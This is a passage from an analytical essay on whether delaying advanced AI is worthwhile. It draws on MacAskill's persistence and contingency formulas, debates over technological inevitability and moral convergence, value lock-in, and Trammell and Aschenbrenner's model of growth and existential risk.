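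Persistence also affects how long a delay should be. We can use another version of the formulas from MacAskill and colleagues, which measures the effect of a small increase in some quantity, such as funding for a project. Here the quantity is the length of the delay, and contingency is the proportional change in expected duration for each additional year of delay.

Imagine that the first year of delay raises the probability of good governance by 1 percentage point, and that each further year adds half as much as the one before. Each year of delay also loses a year of AI's benefits. If good governance makes a difference for 500 years, another year is worthwhile only if it raises the probability by at least 0.2 points. The third year adds 0.25 points and the fourth adds 0.125, so the best delay is three years. If the difference lasts a million years, the threshold falls to 0.0001 points, and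 the best delay is 14 years.

Two people could therefore agree on how much each year of preparation helps and still disagree on whether to delay AI for three years or fourteen. Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A delay of that length is much easier to justify if its effects on governance last a very long time.

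### Changes that were coming anyway

If a delay secures something good that would have come anyway, it has only brought that good forward. The same is true of a permanent speed-up that was bound to happen. Ord extends this point to other lasting improvements. Someone who makes a scientific discovery usually only brings it forward by the years until another person would have made it. Ord thinks the same doubt applies to many proposals to improve the whole future by some proportion, for instance by improving health or social institutions.

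Jakob illustrates this with two equally valuable measures that would both last until the end of humanity. By default, society would adopt the first one step from now and the second two steps from now. If we can adopt only one today, adopting the second is worth twice as much, because we bring it forward by two steps instead of one.

A delay to AI might bring forward safety rules in the same way. Suppose a one-year delay gives governments time to agree on inspections of AI laboratories before advanced AI arrives, and they would otherwise have agreed three years after it arrived. The delay gains three years of inspections and loses one year of AI's benefits. The two are fairly close, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much good the inspections do each year. The gain would be far larger if, without the delay, a company could use its AI to take power permanently during the three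 years before inspections began, because the inspections would then come too late to prevent it.

Ord describes several kinds of change to which the objection does not apply. These include saving something irreplaceable from permanent destruction, and improving humanity's values shortly before they become locked in, since nobody could make the same improvement afterwards. Preventing an existential catastrophe is the clearest case, because the loss is by definition irreversible or nearly so. If a delay prevents human extinction, then without the delay there would have been no later generation to put things right.

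History has examples of both high and low contingency, though historians disagree about many of them. The case that agriculture was inevitable may be even stronger than Ord's count of at least five independent origins suggests. *Let's go fishing*, a quantitative study of how small-scale societies obtain food, reports that researchers have identified at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals.

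The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a review that Blattman quotes on his blog, describes its timing, location and cause as "unsolved puzzles". If we do not know why it happened, we can hardly say how much later it would otherwise have happened. Ord gives the phonetic alphabet as another example of a breakthrough that occurred only once and may have permanently sped up progress.

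### Whether AI itself was bound to come

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest claim that advanced AI is bound to come. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose, and that trying to hold AI back can only "delay the inevitable". They have a stake in this claim, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they end the essay by inviting engineers to join them.

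Their main evidence is that different people often make the same invention at almost the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Without Bell, the world would probably have had the telephone about as soon. They also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it.

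Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but they say that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country a real advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, because no other weapon could replace them and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

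In a draft titled *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr disputes what we can infer from simultaneous inventions. They may show that no individual inventor was necessary, but the inventors shared background knowledge that might never have existed. He says the right question about the light bulb is whether other cultures would eventually have invented it if the West had never discovered electricity. He thinks they would not, and that without the West humanity would probably never have had digital computers or antibiotics either.

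Mokyr's argument gives us reason to doubt that AI was inevitable in 1500, but much weaker reason to doubt that it is inevitable now. The background knowledge exists, and researchers in many countries share it. If one company stops, others can carry on from nearly the same point. Advanced AI could still fail to arrive if governments kept up an effective worldwide ban, but the history of technologies that nobody tried to ban is poor evidence of how likely that is.

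If AI is bound to come, the only loss from a delay is the extra years without it. This weakens Barnett's own warning in the 2023 debate that a temporary moratorium might become permanent. If countries cannot give up a technology as useful as AI, a permanent halt is unlikely.

Even if technology is inevitable, society may not be. According to Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy thinks different histories would end up with similar kinds of technology but would differ in timing, order and detail. He suggests they could converge if only a small part of what is technically possible is useful, and if inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. But the order could matter a great deal for AI, since a safety method may be of little use if it arrives after the system it was meant to control.

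Barnett and colleagues go further and say that the course of civilization is roughly fixed. They point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish and the Aztecs had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, monarchs, nobles and professional armies. If societies always converged like this, a delay to AI could hardly change how the future was governed. But the Spanish had developed steel weapons and ocean-going ships sooner, and partly for that reason (disease and local allies also helped) they conquered the Aztecs and replaced their rulers, laws and religion. Even if both societies were on the same technological path, which one was further along when they met greatly affected how Mexico was governed afterwards.

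Two replies to the essay dispute its view of human choice. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accepts that humanity does not coordinate well now, but argues that it could get better at acting together and that a more deliberate civilization could choose which technologies to develop. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that we can already develop some technologies ahead of others. If either is right, a delay could be contingent in a way that past inventions were not, because it could give people time to coordinate choices that nobody coordinated before.

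### A second set of definitions

The original formulas work best when an event changes how long a feature lasts, and they fail when it changes only how good the feature is. Suppose that a delay leaves the length of a well-governed future unchanged but makes every year of it 1 per cent better. Then ΔT is zero, so contingency is zero and calculating significance means dividing by zero, even though the delay has done some good.

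MacAskill and colleagues offer another set of definitions that handles this case:

Sig′ = V ÷ T, Per′ = T, Con′ = ΔV ÷ V.

Significance is now the feature's average value over its whole duration if the event happens, and contingency is the share of its total value that depends on the event. In the four-period example, significance is 15/4, persistence is still 4, and contingency is 9/15, so the product is still 9. If the future becomes 1 per cent better, total value rises from, say, 100 to 101, and contingency is 1/101, just under 1 per cent.

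These definitions also make each factor easier to interpret, because only contingency now depends on what would have happened otherwise. But contingency becomes harder to estimate, since it has to include every way the event changes the feature's value. If a feature adds the same value every year and the event does not alter that value, both sets of definitions give the same factors.

They also suggest treating the probability that a feature exists as a fourth factor. Persistence then means how long the feature would last if it came about. For the well-governed future, persistence is a million years, probability is 51 per cent, and contingency is 1/51. The product is again 10,000 years, which is then multiplied by the value of each year.

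For small changes, contingency is roughly the sum of the proportional changes in significance, persistence and probability. We can therefore treat "a well-governed future with advanced AI" as a single feature and add up the delay's effects on it. If the delay makes this future 2 per cent more likely, shortens it by one part in a million and makes it 0.5 per cent worse, its expected value rises by about 1.5 per cent, and the lost time hardly affects that total.

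### Choosing what to measure

Judging a delay as a whole requires considering more than one feature, and we can safely add the results only if each feature contributes value separately. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that such a list of features may be hard to find. The benefits of AI and good governance are an obvious example of the difficulty, because AI may do much more good in a well-governed society.

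Suppose that society produces 1 unit of value a year without AI, 10 with AI and good governance, and 2 with AI and bad governance. In a well-governed society AI adds 9 units a year, and in a society with AI good governance adds 8. Adding both to the original 1 unit would give 18 instead of the true total of 10, because the two gains overlap. Comparing whole histories avoids this double counting. On these figures, a one-year delay that raises the probability of good governance from 50 to 51 per cent loses about 5 units by postponing AI and gains about 80,000 by improving governance. The overlap changes the size of both effects, but the gain from governance is still far larger.

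The way we describe a feature can also change how contingent it seems. *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent as a particular novel, but if Brontë had never written it, other Victorians would still have written novels about governesses. Similarly, "having advanced AI in 2035" may depend entirely on avoiding a delay, while "having advanced AI at some point" hardly depends on it. If we compare going ahead on time with a one-year delay, the first description gives a persistence of one year and a contingency of 1, and the second gives a persistence of a million years and a contingency of one in a million. Both products are one year, but someone who quotes only the contingency can make the same delay sound decisive or trivial.

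In *The Problem with Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher B. V. E. Hyde criticises the method more broadly, calling it a simplified version of the felicific calculus, the old utilitarian procedure for measuring pleasures by qualities such as intensity, duration and certainty. He mistakenly matches contingency with certainty. Hunters were nearly certain to wipe out the glyptodonts, which is why MacAskill thinks no single group of hunters made much difference.

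Hyde also complains that MacAskill neglects repetition. A measure that lasts only a hundred years may still do good for much longer, because the next generation can adopt it again. The formulas can allow for this, since T includes all the time a feature is present, whoever keeps it going. But if later generations would have adopted the measure whether or not we did, their efforts increase its persistence and reduce its contingency by the same factor, so our contribution stays the same. If each generation can restore good governance for itself, then delaying AI to secure it now helps only until the next generation would have restored it anyway.

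The most serious risk is choosing features that all favour the same conclusion. An assessment that covers only the benefits of AI will always find that a delay is a loss, while one that covers only the extra time for regulators will probably find that it is a gain. For example, a one-year delay might make good governance one percentage point more likely, but also make a ruinous war between rival powers half a percentage point more likely. The two changes would cancel out if the war's effects lasted as long as those of good governance and were twice as bad per year as good governance is good.

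## Whether a later AI transition would reach the same outcome

If a delay makes good governance more likely, the benefit depends on how long well-governed societies stay different from badly governed ones. A similar question applies to the whole AI transition, the period in which advanced AI arrives. Perhaps every civilization that survives the transition will eventually reach much the same condition. If so, a delay that doesn't change the chance of survival only postpones that outcome.

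### Beckstead and Bostrom on convergence

Beckstead raised this issue in 2013, when he questioned Bostrom's argument that astronomical waste means we should put safety first. He objected that this follows only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to improve the far future, and that other trajectory changes, such as better social norms, might be easier to bring about.

Bostrom replied by email that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because a civilization stuck forever in a very poor state has lost most of its potential. He thought the concept of existential risk was most useful if likely futures fall into two groups, very good and very bad, and that we need a more complicated calculation if they are spread between the extremes. His two reasons to expect two groups were that extinction is nearly all-or-nothing and that many sufficiently good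 civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. Beckstead agreed that a great deal depends on this, but said we would need to be highly confident of this convergence before putting existential risk ahead of all other trajectory changes.

Bostrom's suggestion applies only to civilizations that are good enough to begin with. Even if he is right, a delay could have permanent effects by moving a civilization above or below that threshold. He also accepted that global values and the ability to coordinate might vary by degrees, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them.

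We can roughly estimate how confident in convergence we would need to be to treat a delay as a pure postponement. Suppose that civilizations achieve all of their potential if they converge and a tenth of it if they do not, and that a one-year delay would change the value of the futures without convergence by 1 per cent. In a million-year future, the lost year itself removes about one part in a million of the value. Someone who thinks convergence is 90 per cent likely should then expect the change in trajectory to matter about 110 times as much as the lost year. The two effects are equal only if convergence is about 99.9 per cent likely. The assumed 1 per cent effect may be far too large, but if it is roughly right, we cannot ignore the change in trajectory just because we think convergence is probable.

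### Why people might come to agree

MacAskill (2025) makes the fullest case for and against convergence in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an outcome can be rare among all the possibilities and still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. A rare outcome can also be likely without anyone aiming for it, as with wings, which evolved several times.

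People might likewise reach a very good future by coming to agree on what it would be. They already widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes are partly about facts. For instance, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle such disputes and point out errors in reasoning. It might also be much better than people at moral philosophy, which Bostrom has suggested even our greatest thinkers can barely do.

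Past moral progress gives some support to this hope. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended rights to women and adopted democracy, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democratic. If people reliably converged on the truth and acted on it, even a world dictator might create an excellent future. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed this.

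Wealth could also help. People soon run out of things to buy for themselves, whereas there is nearly always more good to do for others. If AI makes people millions of times richer, even those with only a weak wish to do good might spend most of their money on it. Altruists may also save more than other people because they care about future people, and so own a growing share of the world's wealth.

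### Why the target may be narrow

Convergence would matter less if a wide range of futures were nearly as good as the best. A delay could then change what kind of civilization we become without making it much better or worse. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that probably only a narrow range of futures is that good.

They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of its value, and a mostly-great future has at least half. They measure value by comparing gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best one if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction.

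Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society most of us would consider close to ideal could still lose most of its possible value through a single mistake, which the people living in it might never notice. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with no war and very little animal suffering.

If adding happy lives makes the world better, a society that stays in one solar system makes the mistake of forgoing almost everything it could have achieved. People might also own digital minds and treat them as tools when they deserve rights, or give votes to minds that multiply so quickly that humans lose control of society. A society could also be wrong about wellbeing. It might devote itself to friendship and achievement when only pleasant experience matters, wasting resources that could have produced far more pleasure,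 or it might waste resources on blissful machines when friendship and achievement matter in themselves.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be like a product of several factors, so that doing badly on one greatly reduces the total. In their simplest model, a society gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, and the value of its future is the product of the five scores. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures have at least half that value.

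The result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If a society that gets one right tends to get the others right too, great futures are much more common. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the average product rises to about 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures are at least half as valuable as a future at the 99.9th percentile. If the factors are linked in this way, a delay that made society generally wiser could improve all of them at once.

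The essay also examines which moral theories make the target narrow. Under theories where value is proportional to the resources used well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because it would use only one of the galaxies within reach. Other theories limit how much good humanity can add. A modest society could nearly reach this limit, but if the theory counts harms separately from goods, a very small proportion of harm can undo the achievement. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a civilization spread over 10²² stars fails to be mostly great if it puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use.

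Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a small group of theories on which great futures are common. These theories subtract harms from goods, then limit how much good humanity can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such theories are implausible, because a tiny change in the balance between vast amounts of good and harm could turn a future as bad as extinction into a eutopia.

The essay acknowledges a drawback of the narrow view. If a common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best future, we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would find this hard to accept. They can reject it by denying that futures have values we can compare in this way, a position the essay mostly sets aside. For someone who takes that position, a delay that led to one good society instead of another might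 make little difference.

### Why reflection may not bring agreement

A narrow target is easier to hit if enough people aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt in "Convergence and Compromise" that most people will. That would require most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to bring such a future about.

They think that present agreement is weak evidence of later agreement because people value health and wealth for many different purposes. Once everyone is healthy and rich, those purposes may lead people to want different things. Someone who wants the most pleasure possible and someone who wants the most understanding possible both benefit from better medicine, but with advanced technology they might create very different lives. Some agreement may also result from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government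 pressed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who start together and each walk 10 metres are still close, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. If their views wandered at random, the expected distance between them would grow with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. Someone who expects agreement thinks that reflection does not wander at random, because good arguments lead people towards the same views. The comparison shows what happens if good arguments do not have this effect, so the disagreement is about whether they do.

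If there are objective moral truths, AI might help everyone find them. But those truths could be strange or demanding, and people might avoid learning them, or learn them and not act on them. If there are no such truths, people's conclusions depend on their starting values and how they choose to reflect. Even two people who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of mind can have them.

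Past moral progress may not continue either. We approve of the changes that produced our own values, and liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies. If so, they could fade when human labour is no longer needed. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, but chickens cannot do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain. Values may not be converging even now. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, without having checked it, a study by Jackson and Medvedev that found a growing gap over the past 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

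The evidence on wealth and generosity is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. If we leave out what they reinvest, philanthropy might be 20 to 50 per cent of their spending, which fits the optimistic argument better. But if AI makes people far richer, they could also find new ways to spend on themselves, such as living for thousands of years or owning more galaxies than their rivals.

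### Trade between people who disagree

People do not have to agree about morality if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority began with little power. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, and that it might work even if only one person in a million both had the right moral view and wanted to act on it.

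People can also compromise on how to use the same resources. If some want beings to be happy and others want them to be wise, they could agree to create beings that are both. Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by finding agreements nobody had thought of and making contracts impossible to break.

But trade works badly between people who want as much as possible of different things. If two groups each want every galaxy for a different, exact purpose, neither can give any up without losing something it values. Trade also fails if a small group seizes power, because the people with the right moral view may be outside it, with nothing to bargain with. A majority could also ban something it hardly cares about but a minority values highly.

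Threats are another danger. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort money from someone who does. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats. This reduces the value of the future by only 2 percentage points if harms and goods count equally, but it makes the future worse than extinction if harms count a hundred times as much.

MacAskill estimates that the future will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value if we survive. He had put the figure below 1 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*, so he has become more optimistic about convergence and trade. He also thinks we have more than an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century. If we take the chance of survival as 80 per cent and the value of the future as 10 per cent of its potential, raising that value to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing all risk of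 a catastrophe. These figures are his own judgement, but if they are even roughly right, a delay could do a great deal of good or harm without affecting our chance of survival.

### How AI could make an outcome last

None of this would give a delay lasting effects if each generation could correct the mistakes of the previous one. But MacAskill argues in "Persistent Path-Dependence" that history has been changeable mainly because people lacked the means to control what came after them, and that AI may soon provide those means. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always settles in one of the slots.

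People often call this kind of permanence lock-in, but they define the term differently. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson uses it for a time when the values that control actions stop changing, and this is where he disagrees with the book. MacAskill now prefers a broader definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world becomes locked in when we go from being quite uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run to being much less uncertain. On this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if China or the United States came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had become dominant could still affect everything that followed.

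MacAskill begins with technologies that would give people more control over the future. A government could train an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then build police and military robots that obey that AI. It could keep copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As newer versions learned and changed, it could restart the original to check that they still had the same goal, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

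Death would no longer limit how long a ruler stayed in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did not want to live for ever could pass on their values by designing their successors, since most new minds would probably be AI systems whose preferences people could choose. Such a regime could create citizens who supported it, so it would not need to spy on them. People might also alter their own minds, and a religious believer could make his faith immune to any future evidence.

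AI could also remove many of the things that have upset rulers' plans in the past. New technology would stop disrupting society once people had invented nearly everything possible. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters. A single world power would face no foreign competitors, and even without one, borders might stop moving if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks defence is more likely than not to have this advantage between stars, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in full view. The groups that first claimed other star systems might then keep them indefinitely. He adds that the first claims could come soon after advanced AI, since launching small probes to every star in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

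Rulers would not need all of these technologies at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and use those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works if the danger of losing power falls fast enough. If a regime had a 20 per cent chance of falling in its first decade and that chance halved every decade, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the chance stayed at 20 per cent per decade, the regime would have only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

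History offers better evidence that rulers will try to entrench themselves than that they will succeed. The clearest success among MacAskill's examples is the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England, another of his examples, burned Protestants to restore Catholicism, but within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. Hitler held power for twelve years and the Khmer Rouge for less than four. The US Constitution has preserved some of its framers' values for more than two centuries, but that is very short compared with the periods at stake here. MacAskill chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. None of these rulers had the technologies he describes, so their failures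 are weak evidence about rulers who have them.

MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Even on his view, most of the variance would remain.

### Why the date may not matter

Even if MacAskill is right that the AI transition will permanently settle much of the future, delaying it wouldn't necessarily change the odds of each outcome. A lottery's result is permanent, and holding the draw a week later would almost certainly produce different numbers, but everyone would have the same chance of winning. Moving an election by a week can change each candidate's chance of winning, because voters can change their minds in that time.

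The date of the AI transition affects the expected outcome only if the conditions that determine what becomes permanent are likely to differ between an earlier and a later transition. These conditions might include which country is ahead, how widely power is shared, what people value and how well governments work. Even if they differ, the expected value of the future stays the same if the differences are equally likely to make the outcome better or worse by the same amount.

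Suppose that one of two coalitions will gain permanent control of advanced AI. The future will achieve 12 per cent of its potential under the first coalition and 8 per cent under the second. If the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the expected value is 10.4 per cent. A great deal depends on who wins, but a one-year delay leaves the expected value unchanged, and is a pure postponement, unless it changes the first coalition's chance of winning.

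If the delay reduced the first coalition's chance to 59 per cent, the expected value would fall to 10.36 per cent. This loss, nearly 0.4 per cent of the value of the future, is almost 4,000 times the loss from a one-year postponement in a million-year future. The effect of such a delay is the change in probability multiplied by the difference in value between the two outcomes. MacAskill's mechanisms give reason to think this difference could be large and lasting, but they do not show that a delay would change the probability.

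A delay can change the probability of a given outcome only if important conditions change in the meantime, which would not happen if it postponed all progress equally. One country's lead over another might disappear within a year or two. Moral attitudes usually take decades to change, so a short delay would have less effect on the values people build into the first generation of digital minds.

Even slow changes could matter, though. If patient altruists owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth and their wealth grew 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they would own about 1.02 per cent after a one-year delay and about 6.8 per cent after a century. If the value of the future were proportional to their share, even the one-year change would outweigh the loss from postponement by about 20,000 to 1. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that patient people may pursue the wrong things, in which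 case the growth of their wealth might do no good or even do harm.

Sometimes the order of events matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the outcome of a bargain over how to use the galaxies might depend on when people make it. While they are still fairly poor, most people might give up any claim to distant galaxies in exchange for a long and comfortable life. Once they are rich, they may want more galaxies for themselves, and a minority with better plans for the galaxies would have to offer them much more. Delaying AI by a year would improve the bargain only if people used the year to reach an agreement before AI made them rich.

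## How a delay could change the risk of catastrophe

During a year's delay, people may come to better understand the AI they are building, which would make the AI transition safer. But humanity would also face another year of risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and existing AI systems.

The danger during a year of delay is a state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. The danger of the AI transition is a transition risk, which people face once, when they go through a change. Families living on the slope of a volcano face a state risk every year they stay, while crossing by boat to a safer island is a transition risk. Waiting for better weather makes the crossing safer, but it also makes an eruption before they leave more likely.

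The blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk* plots the chance that humanity is still alive at each date. A constant state risk makes the curve fall exponentially, while a transition risk makes it drop suddenly. At a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 90.5 per cent, so the century is as dangerous as a single transition with a 9.5 per cent risk.

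Ord relates the two kinds of risk to his kinds of ending. Transition risk roughly matches his progress-driven end time, because delaying all progress by a year postpones the danger without changing its size. With state risk, the same delay adds a year at today's level of danger.

### When waiting makes survival more likely

Let s be the state risk for one year, p₀ the transition risk if advanced AI arrives on time, and p₁ the transition risk if it arrives a year later. Without a delay, the chance of survival is 1 − p₀. With a delay, humanity must survive both the year and the transition, so the chance is (1 − s)(1 − p₁). The delay therefore reduces total risk if

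p₀ − p₁ > s(1 − p₁).

The fall in transition risk must be larger than the year's state risk, though the factor 1 − p₁ makes this slightly easier to meet. A catastrophe during the wait makes no difference if the transition would have killed everyone anyway.

The table shows how a one-year delay changes the chance of survival, in percentage points, if the transition risk would otherwise be 10 per cent. The figures are illustrative.

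| Transition risk after the delay | State risk 0.1% a year | State risk 0.5% a year | State risk 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | +0.91 | +0.55 | −0.82 |
| 9.9% | +0.01 | −0.35 | −1.70 |
| 10% (no safety progress) | −0.09 | −0.45 | −1.80 |

Almost any of these changes is far larger than the one part in a million that a year's postponement loses in a million-year future.

Safety work may achieve less each year as the easier problems run out. Suppose that every year of waiting removes a tenth of the remaining transition risk, so that it falls from 10 per cent to 9 after one year and 8.1 after two. At a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a delay of 22 years gives the best chance of survival, raising it from 90 per cent to nearly 97. At 0.5 per cent, the best delay is seven years. At 2 per cent, even the first year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

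Only the danger that advanced AI would remove counts as a reason to hurry. If AI would halve the yearly state risk, a year's delay adds only half of that year's risk. Natural dangers matter very little, since Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century. Even if AI could stop every asteroid and supervolcano, a year's delay would have to lower transition risk by only about a thousandth of a percentage point to offset the added natural risk. The case for hurrying therefore depends on human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and on whether AI would protect us from them. Those dangers may also grow during the delay, because delaying AI alone does not stop biologists from learning how to make worse pathogens.

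### Why faster growth might be safer

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who care about long-term survival should usually want technology to develop faster. Their simplest model contains only state risk, so the hazard rate, δ (the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time), depends only on the level of technology, A. The hazard rate may rise or fall as technology advances, but it is never zero. Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the hazard rate curve over all time, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X).

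Since technology passes through every level once, they can add up the risk by level of technology instead of by date:

X = ∫ (δ(A) ÷ Ȧ) dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances at that level. Each level adds its hazard rate multiplied by the time civilization spends there, so moving faster reduces the risk at every level.

For example, suppose civilization must pass through three stages, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent a year, before it is safe. If each stage lasts 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82 per cent. The chance rises to about 85 per cent if each stage lasts 40 years and falls to about 79 per cent if each lasts 60. People living in the first stage might still think faster progress was making them less safe, because shortening each stage from 50 to 40 years would bring the most dangerous stage ten years sooner.

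This only works if the hazard rate eventually falls far enough. Otherwise, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so a temporary speed-up cannot make survival any less likely. Stopping would not prevent catastrophe either. A civilization that stayed for ever at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a thousand years and almost none of surviving for ten thousand.

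To explain why the future might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. The planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and the hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same. But if people keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the hazard rate falls to half what it was.

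A poor society has urgent uses for its money and a less valuable future to protect, so the planner at first accepts each new danger. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, and eventually the planner starts paying for safety. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, as pollution does in some models of economic growth. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

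In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, year 0 stands for 1949. The hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent in 2024, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's work on climate change, and it peaks around 2049. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and holding all technology at its 2024 level for ten years would lower it by about 0.65 points. They chose the simulation's inputs to illustrate the model, so the 65 per cent is not an estimate of our prospects.

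Faster growth is safe in this model because it leads people to adopt very strict safety policy sooner. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's parameters, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent because people give up the rest for safety. They say their argument does not support opposing the regulation of risky technologies. They mention Marc Andreessen, an investor whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* rejects heavy regulation of AI, and say that anyone who wants x to stay close to 1, with little consumption given up for safety, needs reasons other than theirs.

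Real governments may not behave like the planner. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but think the policy failures would have to be severe and long-lasting.

### What changes if AI is the hazard

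In the model, everything that affects risk speeds up together, including the technologies that make people safer. A delay to AI does not slow everything equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this reverses the conclusion. Dangerous technology grows in proportion to the time elapsed raised to the power k, while safety measures improve independently and divide the danger by the square of that time. If k is a half, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 13.5 per cent. If technology speeds up so that k is more than 1, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. People who want to slow AI often describe a situation like this, in which laws and safety research advance at the same pace however fast AI develops.

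The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. In slides for a 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. They represent such transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, so that it depends on how fast technology is advancing. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each stretch of progress but multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. If policy stays the same, the risk over that stretch changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1):

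| ζ | Effect of developing the same technology twice as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk falls by about 29% |
| 1 | Risk stays the same |
| 2 | Risk doubles |

The middle case is like Russian roulette, where the danger depends on how many times someone pulls the trigger, not how quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find this assumption in the work of the economist Charles Jones, whose paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. If ζ is 1, stopping for good avoids the remaining dangers, but a delay only postpones them.

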